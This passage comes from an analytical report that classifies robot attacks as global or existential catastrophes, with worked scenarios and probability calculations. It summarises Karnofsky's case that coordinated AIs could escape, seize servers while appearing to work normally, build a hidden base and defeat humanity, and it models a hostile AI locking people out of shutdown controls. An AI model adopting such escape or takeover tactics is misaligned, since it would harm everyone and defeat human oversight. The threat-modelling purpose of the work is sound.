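| Secure energy, repair, surveillance and force | Necessary | People could end the control through any one that they could interrupt |
| No free region strong enough to intervene | Necessary | An outside army could end the control, as in the Netherlands in 1945 |
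| Self-sufficient machine economy | Necessary only if people will not do the work | Human workers can maintain machines |
| Intelligence far above human level | Helpful | It improves planning, but an unimaginative regime can also be stable |
| Millions of robots | Helpful | A small armed fleet might be enough if it controls food and water |
| A high death toll | Helpful at first | It removes opponents, but also workers |

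A single finding should change the estimate more if it rules out something the attacker needs than if it only makes the attack harder. Without superhuman intelligence, the attacker's task is harder but still possible. But the attacker's control will not last if all the robots' electricity comes through a line that people can cut and the attacker has no way to replace it.

### Why a human regime may not need self-sufficient machines

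A government that uses robots against its own people can have loyal workers repair the robots. If each robot needs five hours of maintenance a month, even a fleet of a million might need only about 31,000 full-time technicians. A regime that ruled the whole world would also control the existing mines, power stations and chip factories, and would have people who know how to run them. These workers can train their replacements, so the regime could keep its fleet going for generations without robots that can repair other robots.

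Robots would mainly help such a regime by replacing soldiers who might refuse to shoot. In December 1989 much of the Romanian army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled for 24 years, fled the same day. Armed robots would not change sides unless someone took over their software. The regime would still depend on its technicians, but it could pay a small group very well, watch them closely and keep their families where it could threaten them.

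A regime that rules through robots is still vulnerable, because its technicians can strike and its ruler will eventually die. A dispute over the succession could split the group that holds the command codes, and each side might offer concessions to the public to win support. An AI that kept enforcing a dead ruler's instructions could prevent such a dispute, but the regime would then also depend on the AI's loyalty.

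### Karnofsky's case for a base out of reach

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could win a war against humanity even if none of them were smarter than a person. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He sets aside why AI systems might want to do this, and assumes that they coordinate with one another.

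He begins by assuming that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing used for training could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. That would be more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one.

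Karnofsky accepts that switching off servers would make things harder for the AIs, but argues that they would look for an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and build military equipment. They might use threats or promises to get people to buy the site, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do their normal work. The site would need only enough weapons to make governments hesitate to attack it, as many small countries have today. Keeping AIs scarce might not prevent this, he argues, because an escaped AI could rent or hack the unused computers and copy itself.

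Electricity limits how many AI copies such a base could run. A recent AI chip can do very roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, enough to run ten copies at best, and uses about 1 kilowatt including cooling. Three hundred million copies would need 30 million chips and 30 gigawatts, about the average demand of Great Britain. Karnofsky suggests that a huge population might fit into a small space, possibly underground, but with today's chips a 100-megawatt site could run only about a million copies. A million expert workers would still be a formidable opponent, and people would have little reason to suspect a data centre that looked ordinary.

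Karnofsky also answers three other objections:

- **AIs have no bodies.** They could pay or persuade people to act for them and operate robots remotely. He compares them to a vast number of skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation using only the internet.
- **Many companies and governments will have AI, so none could dominate.** He replies that this does not help if the AIs side with one another against people.
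- **People would see warning signs.** He expects some, but notes that in revolutions people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

The reply about the balance of power is the most doubtful because it assumes that AIs coordinate. If a large share of them stayed on people's side, the same numbers would strengthen the defenders. The reply about bodies is more convincing for the start of an attack than for its later stages. A base that rents servers and buys chips depends on the human economy for repairs, and would lose that support in an open war unless it had captured the suppliers.

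Karnofsky's argument is therefore a better reason to raise P(not stopped) than P(no recovery if not stopped). He has also claimed that advanced AI could keep a society stable for billions of years, but in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he counts this among the weakest parts of his wider case and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### Measuring the loss by expected value

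The recovery test produces a probability, but people often want to know whether an existential catastrophe has happened. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, consider a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. Calling this an existential catastrophe seems right at the time of the takeover but odd if humanity later escapes.

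Their solution is to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. For a robot takeover, the calculation can be as simple as this:

Share of expected value lost = (1 − *e*) × (1 − *v*)

Here *e* is the chance of eventually escaping and recovering fully, and *v* is the value of a future under the robots as a share of what people could have expected without the attack. Greaves sets the value of immediate, painless extinction at zero, so *v* is zero if robot rule is as bad as that and negative if it is worse. She thinks a "large fraction" could reasonably mean 50% or 90%. If *v* is zero, a takeover with a 1% chance of escape loses 99% of expected value and counts as existential at either threshold. With a 30% chance of escape, it loses 70% and counts as existential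 only at the 50% threshold.

This definition also works when humanity's prospects change after the takeover. If the last hope of escape disappears a century later, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count a second existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value has gone. If people break free instead, the takeover still counts as an existential catastrophe, and the escape counts as an "existential eucatastrophe", a sudden large gain in expected value.

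Calculating the share of value lost requires putting a value on whole futures. The recovery test avoids most of that, and both methods need the same estimate of the chance of escape. For most scenarios, it is simpler to report P(existential) and calculate the share of value lost only when a yes-or-no answer is unavoidable.

### How long a reversal may take

Any fixed limit on how long recovery can take, such as a century, would be arbitrary, even though "permanent" may seem to mean very little if a revolt after three thousand years counts as recovery.

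A better approach is to ask whether escape is likely to come before something rules it out. Let *h* be the yearly chance that people break free, and *x* the yearly chance that they die out or lose their last means of escape. If both stay constant:

P(people escape first) = *h* / (*h* + *x*)

If *h* is 0.1% and *x* is 0.01%, people escape first 91% of the time, usually after several centuries. If *h* is 0.001%, they escape first 9% of the time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe an extreme case in which people have no chance of escaping a regime, which lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano ends farming and kills everyone. In their view, the worst of the damage happens at the takeover, not the eruption.

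If the robots' rule ended after three thousand years, nearly all of a billion-year future would remain. The description of the scenario should still include the suffering of the hundred generations who lived under the robots, even if it doesn't change how the harm is classified. Greaves shows that enough suffering could change the classification under a definition based purely on expected value. In her example, a sadist creates and tortures an astronomical number of people, and life returns to normal after they die. She suggests that a definition could exclude such cases by requiring the loss to be permanent.

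### Whether a worse civilisation counts as recovery

Survivors might rebuild a society that is poorer, crueller or more fearful than today's. If that counts as recovery, a grim result could pass the test. Otherwise, someone has to decide which societies are good enough.

*Democratising Risk* objects to that kind of decision. It argues that defining existential risk by a loss of value ties the subject to one group's values, and that researchers should study the risks separately from the question of which forms of society are good. The recovery test partly separates the two, because it depends on whether people can still improve their technology and change how they are governed. A harsh kingdom that its subjects could one day reform would pass, unlike a comfortable society in which robots prevented all change.

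The test still includes a value judgement, because it treats the freedom to change as essential. Someone who valued stability above everything might reject it. But people with very different ideas of a good society can usually agree on whether a given society can change, which is easier than agreeing on what its future is worth.

### Whether the label leads to neglect

An attack that killed four billion people but left the rest free to rebuild would be classed as a global catastrophe rather than an existential one. Officials might then put their money and attention elsewhere. Some people do choose their work on this basis. Karnofsky writes that he wants to focus on the risks that "could matter for billions of years", and that if AI's biggest dangers were social ills such as unemployment and propaganda, he would probably still be helping people in low-income countries.

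The class describes one feature of a disaster and should not determine a budget. Whoever assigns the class can reduce the danger of readers relying on it alone by always giving the expected deaths next to P(existential). "Four billion deaths, 2% chance of permanent loss" is hard to read as a minor problem. Many preparations help with both classes, including stored food, hand-operated switches and a current list of charging sites. Some readers will still look only at the label, so where a single word would mislead, it is better to give only the two numbers.

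### Evidence that would change the class

Changes in the first four rows matter most, because lasting control is impossible without them.

| What to check | Towards existential catastrophe | Towards global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Guarded power stations that can start without the grid | Lines or fuel deliveries that people can cut |
| Repair | Robots or loyal workers keep the fleet at full strength for a year without outside parts | The fleet shrinks every month, or technicians refuse to work |
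| Surveillance | Revolts fail while people are still planning them | Groups meet, travel and farm unnoticed |
| Force | Robots can reach every region | A free region still has an army and factories |
| Command | Control survives a ruler's death or the loss of a data centre | Rival commanders or AI systems fight each other |
| Damage | Farming fails everywhere for longer than food stocks last | At least one region has usable land, seed and tools |
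| Shutdown levers | The attacker holds or has disabled all of them | People can still reach one that they have tested |

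## Three scenarios worked through

The three scenarios below are invented. In the first, a hijacker takes over civilian robots that exist today. In the second, a military government uses a robot army. In the third, an AI system commands an economy of machines that no longer needs people. In each, people have one year to stop the robots. Any number without a named source is an assumption or follows from one, and a classifier with better figures should replace it.

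### A hijacked fleet of humanoids and robotaxis

Waymo had about 4,000 driverless cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

Humanoids are harder to count. For the first half of 2026, the market research company Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 shipped worldwide, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). A rival company counted about 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). But *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports an industry figure of more than 40,000 from China alone. Part of the gap may exist because manufacturers disagree about whether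 a robot on wheels is a humanoid.

Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026) reports that Counterpoint also recorded 16,000 installations in 2025 and expects more than 50,000 shipments in 2026, which would make roughly 66,000 new humanoids in two years. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that, by Counterpoint's count, 33.6% of humanoids in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, 27% into research and data collection, and only 12.8% into manufacturing. A robot at a trade fair or in a laboratory usually has someone nearby who knows how to stop it.

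In this scenario, the hijacker gains control of 10,000 humanoids from one manufacturer and 4,000 robotaxis from one company. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that a single weakness shared by many robots could expose all of them at once, so it makes sense to count whole product lines. The robots recharge at public chargers and company depots and take orders from company servers.

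Staff act first, using the humanoids' hardware-level stops. If nine in ten humanoids have one, staff reach half of those in time, and 97% of the switches work, about 5,600 humanoids keep moving. The companies then disconnect their servers, which prevents new orders. A cautious assumption is that this halts no robots, because the hijacker has changed how they behave when disconnected.

The fleet's batteries would run out well before the hijacker could find another way to charge them, which is assumed to take three days. If people need one hour to recognise the hijacking, three to decide and four to switch off the chargers, the chargers are off eight hours after the attack begins. A fully charged humanoid then has about five hours left and a car in town perhaps ten, so the last car stops at hour 18.

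Some robots will have stopped early to save their charge. If each of the 5,600 humanoids takes one person-hour to find and disable, 700 people could finish in a working day, though they would have to be in the right cities. Vermeer and colleagues suggest requiring each robot to carry a beacon that announces its location and status, which would shorten the search unless the hijacker had turned the beacons off. They also suggest allowing software updates only while a robot is plugged into an authorised charging station. That would slow a hijacker, but it would also prevent the manufacturer from sending the robots a repair once people had switched off the chargers.

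In this scenario, 3,000 people die, most of them hit by cars. Drivers of electric cars would have trouble charging for a few days, but homes and hospitals would keep their power. The government could make things much worse by overreacting. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, Smith and colleagues found that uncertainty about further attacks pushed players towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. For example, shutting off power nationwide to stop robots with less than a day of energy left would kill people and cut off the crews' phones.

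This attack would be terrible but not a global catastrophe, because the number of robots limits how many people they could kill. Even if a hijacker controlled all 66,000 new humanoids and each killed 100 people, which is far too pessimistic, the toll would be 6.6 million, or about 0.08% of the world's population.

With private charging, the fleet would no longer stop within a day. The 5,600 humanoids need about 2.8 megawatts, which three hospital-size generators could supply. If the hijacker had that much power at a protected site and lost 10% of the robots each month, about 1,600 would still be working after a year. They might hold a small town until an army arrived. The harm would stay in the same class unless the fleet were also far larger. That is a reason to redo the inventory regularly, since the company that produced the lower of the two worldwide counts expects yearly shipments to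 reach half a million by 2030.

### A military force with its own fuel and factories

In this scenario, a military government in a large industrial country attacks its neighbours and its own cities, using robots that can carry out their task without a communications link. It starts with 2 million small attack drones, 20,000 ground robots and enough fuel for 90 days. People run its factories, which build 400,000 drones and 1,500 ground robots a month.

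Ukraine already builds drones on roughly this scale. The assumed factories would build 4.8 million a year, and independent analysts expect Ukraine to build 5 or 6 million in 2026, according to TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* (2026). President Zelensky claims 10 million a year, with a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026), but he may have reason to overstate output because he wants to attract foreign money.

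Ukraine's defence ministry had signed contracts for more than 22,000 ground robots by late August 2026, according to *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026). Monthly missions rose from 7,511 in January to 19,969 in July. These were all supply runs and evacuations, so even an army with thousands of ground robots still needs soldiers to hold territory, and the invented government would too.

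Three of the four levers do little here. The government holds the command codes, so nobody else can send a stop order, and people can't get close enough to press a stop button. Jamming makes some drones miss but does not disable robots that navigate by themselves. Cutting the grid would hurt civilians long before the army had used up its 90 days of fuel, although cutting power to the factories alone would help stop production.

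How long the attack can last depends on drone production. If the army uses 500,000 drones a month and the factories run at full output, its stock shrinks by only 100,000 a month and lasts 20 months, well past the one-year deadline. If other countries take a month to agree on an embargo and the factories have parts for two months after that, 1.7 million drones remain when the parts run out. If the workers then strike or flee and output ends, the drones run out about six and a half months after the attack began.

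An embargo could also work without a strike, but less reliably. AP's *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal* reports that Ukrainian drones still rely largely on Chinese magnets, motors, chips, thermal sensors and battery cells. Oleksandr Yakovenko of TAF Industries, a Ukrainian manufacturer, told AP that switching entirely to Western parts could cut production by up to about 60%. If an embargo cut the invented government's drone production by that much, its drones would run out after eight months.

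Embargoes leak, however. The share of Ukraine's imported drone parts that came directly from China fell from nearly 90% at the beginning of 2024 to 28% in the first eight months of 2026, but AP thinks it very likely that many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were Chinese. An analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* (2026) says that Ukraine assembles 99% of its drones itself, but with many imported components. Bombing the assembly workshops would not exploit this dependence on imports.

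Ground robots would disappear more slowly than the drones. If the army loses 10% of them a month and production ends after three months, about 7,200 are left after a year. Real loss rates are uncertain. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claims in *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) that over 500 Russian ground robots were destroyed or knocked out in August. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports that the ministry's total for the year had passed 4,000 by late November, yet the Ukrainian General Staff's count since 2022 was only 3,213. The higher total may include robots that Russian crews later repaired. Ukraine also claims that these losses have forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs, so an army that runs out of robots may keep fighting with human soldiers.

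In this scenario, the war kills 200 million people through fighting, hunger and the loss of electricity and medicine. The 7.8 billion survivors include the populations of whole countries where governments, farms and universities still work.

### Putting numbers into the formula

For the military force, we assume a 20% chance that people fail to stop the robots within a year. The figure isn't higher because the force depends on parts from abroad and on workers who may refuse to cooperate. If people fail, we assume a 50% chance that humanity never recovers. This is pessimistic, since an army still fighting after a year has not necessarily conquered every country, and its ruler will eventually die. If people succeed, we assume a 1% chance of no recovery, because drones leave most farmland usable.

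P(existential) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108 = 10.8%

The most likely result is a global catastrophe, with about one chance in nine (10.8%) that the harm is existential. Cases in which the robots are still in control at the deadline account for 10 of those 10.8 percentage points.

In the next table, only one of the three inputs changes at a time. The ranges in the fourth column are assumptions about how wrong each input could reasonably be.

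| Input | Result if halved | Result if doubled | Range | Result over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(not stopped), 20% | 5.9% | 20.6% | 5% to 60% | 3.5% to 30.4% |
| P(no recovery if not stopped), 50% | 5.8% | 20.8% | 10% to 90% | 2.8% to 18.8% |
| P(no recovery if stopped), 1% | 10.4% | 11.6% | 0.1% to 10% | 10.1% to 18.0% |

Uncertainty about P(not stopped) affects the result most. Halving or doubling either P(not stopped) or P(no recovery if not stopped) changes the result by about the same amount, but P(not stopped) has a proportionally wider plausible range. A classifier with a week to improve the estimate should therefore find out who works in the factories, which parts they import and how many months of stock they hold.

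The result is most sensitive to P(no recovery if stopped), though its low starting value makes it look unimportant. Adding five percentage points to it raises the result by 4 points, while adding five to P(not stopped) raises it by about 2.5, and adding five to P(no recovery if not stopped) raises it by 1. A long blackout that cut P(not stopped) from 20% to 15% but raised P(no recovery if stopped) from 1% to 5% would therefore raise the result slightly, to about 11.8%.

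The three inputs can also all be wrong in the same direction. The result is 0.6% if they are all at the bottom of their ranges and 58% if they are all at the top.

Loyal workers are the kind of change that moves two inputs at once. They would keep the factories running and could design around missing parts. Vyriy, a Ukrainian drone maker, imported nearly 90% of the components in its attack drones from China three years ago, and its founder told AP that 70% to 80% now come from Ukraine. Workers like these would also maintain the robots for decades if the government won. Suppose that P(not stopped) rises to 70% and P(no recovery if not stopped) to 80%:

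P(existential) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 56.3%

The harm would then be more likely existential than not, even though the government has exactly the same robots, fuel and factories as before.

### A robot economy that supplies itself

The last scenario is set decades from now. A billion robots run their own power stations, mines, repair shops and chip plants, and do most of the work that people depend on. The single AI system that directs them turns hostile.

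Such an economy could arise without anyone planning an attack. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* points out that a humanoid uses much the same kinds of parts as a car and should cost tens of thousands of dollars at car-industry volumes. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This estimate excludes electricity and repairs, and no robot on sale today can replace a worker so completely. But even a payback time of two years would give companies a strong reason to buy.

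Using input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, Forethought also estimates that the economy could double roughly once a year if labour were free. That estimate holds even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, and Forethought does not expect shortages of raw materials to prevent such growth.

At that rate, people would have to destroy more than 60 million of the billion robots every month to shrink the fleet. That is more than 120,000 times the 500 ground robots that Ukraine claims to have destroyed in August 2026.

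None of the four levers works well against this economy. Robots designed by other robots may have no stop button, and people could reach only a small share of those that do. The robots need about 500 gigawatts of power, but they guard and repair the power stations that supply it. Their computing runs on board and in many data centres, so there is no single link to cut. Machines have replaced the suppliers who could once have withheld parts.

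People would also be too slow. In this scenario, they need ten days to recognise the attack, agree on a response and carry it out, while the AI needs one day to shut them out of the remaining controls. Better preparation might halve the ten days, but they would still be four days late.

In this scenario, 50 million people die, a quarter as many as in the war with the military government. Almost 8 billion survive, but the machines control their food, water and electricity. Few survivors can repair a tractor or run a waterworks, because robots took over that work long ago. Vermeer and colleagues note a milder version of this problem: people trained to restore infrastructure could be scarce after an attack if robots had been doing their jobs. The lack of skilled people also makes victory dangerous. If people somehow switched off every robot, they would lose the machines that harvest and deliver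 their food, so P(no recovery if stopped) should be well above the 1% in the last example.

The harm in this scenario is more likely than not existential, because people probably can't stop the robots and the fleet as a whole doesn't wear out. The existential harm would be permanent subjugation, and the AI may never need to kill anyone else.

A lack of new chips would probably reverse that verdict. Suppose the robots can make everything except advanced processors, and the fighting destroyed the plants that supplied them. If processors last six years on average and fail at a constant rate, about 36 million of the billion robots would still have a working one after 20 years, and about 240,000 after 50. Robot rule would last for decades, and many people would live their whole lives under it, but it would eventually end. The harm would be a global catastrophe, provided that survivors relearned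 enough farming and engineering to manage without the machines.

That depends on the AI failing to build its own chip plant, even though it would have decades to try and could force any surviving chip engineers to help. A classifier should therefore accept this reversal only if there is a specific reason the AI could not restart production, such as the loss of both the essential machines and the people who know how to make them.

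### The scenarios side by side

The military government kills four times as many people as the AI system, yet its attack is much less likely to be existential. All the numbers in the table are assumed or calculated from assumptions.

| | Hijacked fleet | Military force | Robot economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs the robots | An outside hijacker | A military government | An AI system |
| Inventory | 10,000 humanoids and 4,000 robotaxis | 2 million small drones and 20,000 ground robots | 1 billion robots |
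| Built-in stops | Halt about 4,400 humanoids | Almost no effect | Reach very few robots |
| Cut to power | Stops the last car after 18 hours | Slow, because fuel lasts 90 days | Fails, because robots guard their own supply |
| Cut to communications | Prevents new orders | Little effect | Little effect |
| Cut to production | Too slow to matter | Exhausts the drones in six to eight months | People have nothing left to withhold |
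| Time available | People need 8 hours and have 3 days | People need six to eight months and have 12 | People need 10 days and have 1 |
| Cost to people | 3,000 deaths; a few days without public chargers | 200 million deaths; long shortages | 50 million deaths; loss of all control |
| State of the survivors | Society intact | 7.8 billion people, with many working countries | Almost 8 billion people who depend on the machines |
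| Class | Below a global catastrophe | Global catastrophe, with a 10.8% chance of existential harm | Existential catastrophe, more likely than not |
| Change that reverses the verdict | Private charging: the fleet lasts for months, though the class stays the same | Loyal workers: the chance of existential harm rises to 56.3% | No chip supply: robot rule ends after some decades |
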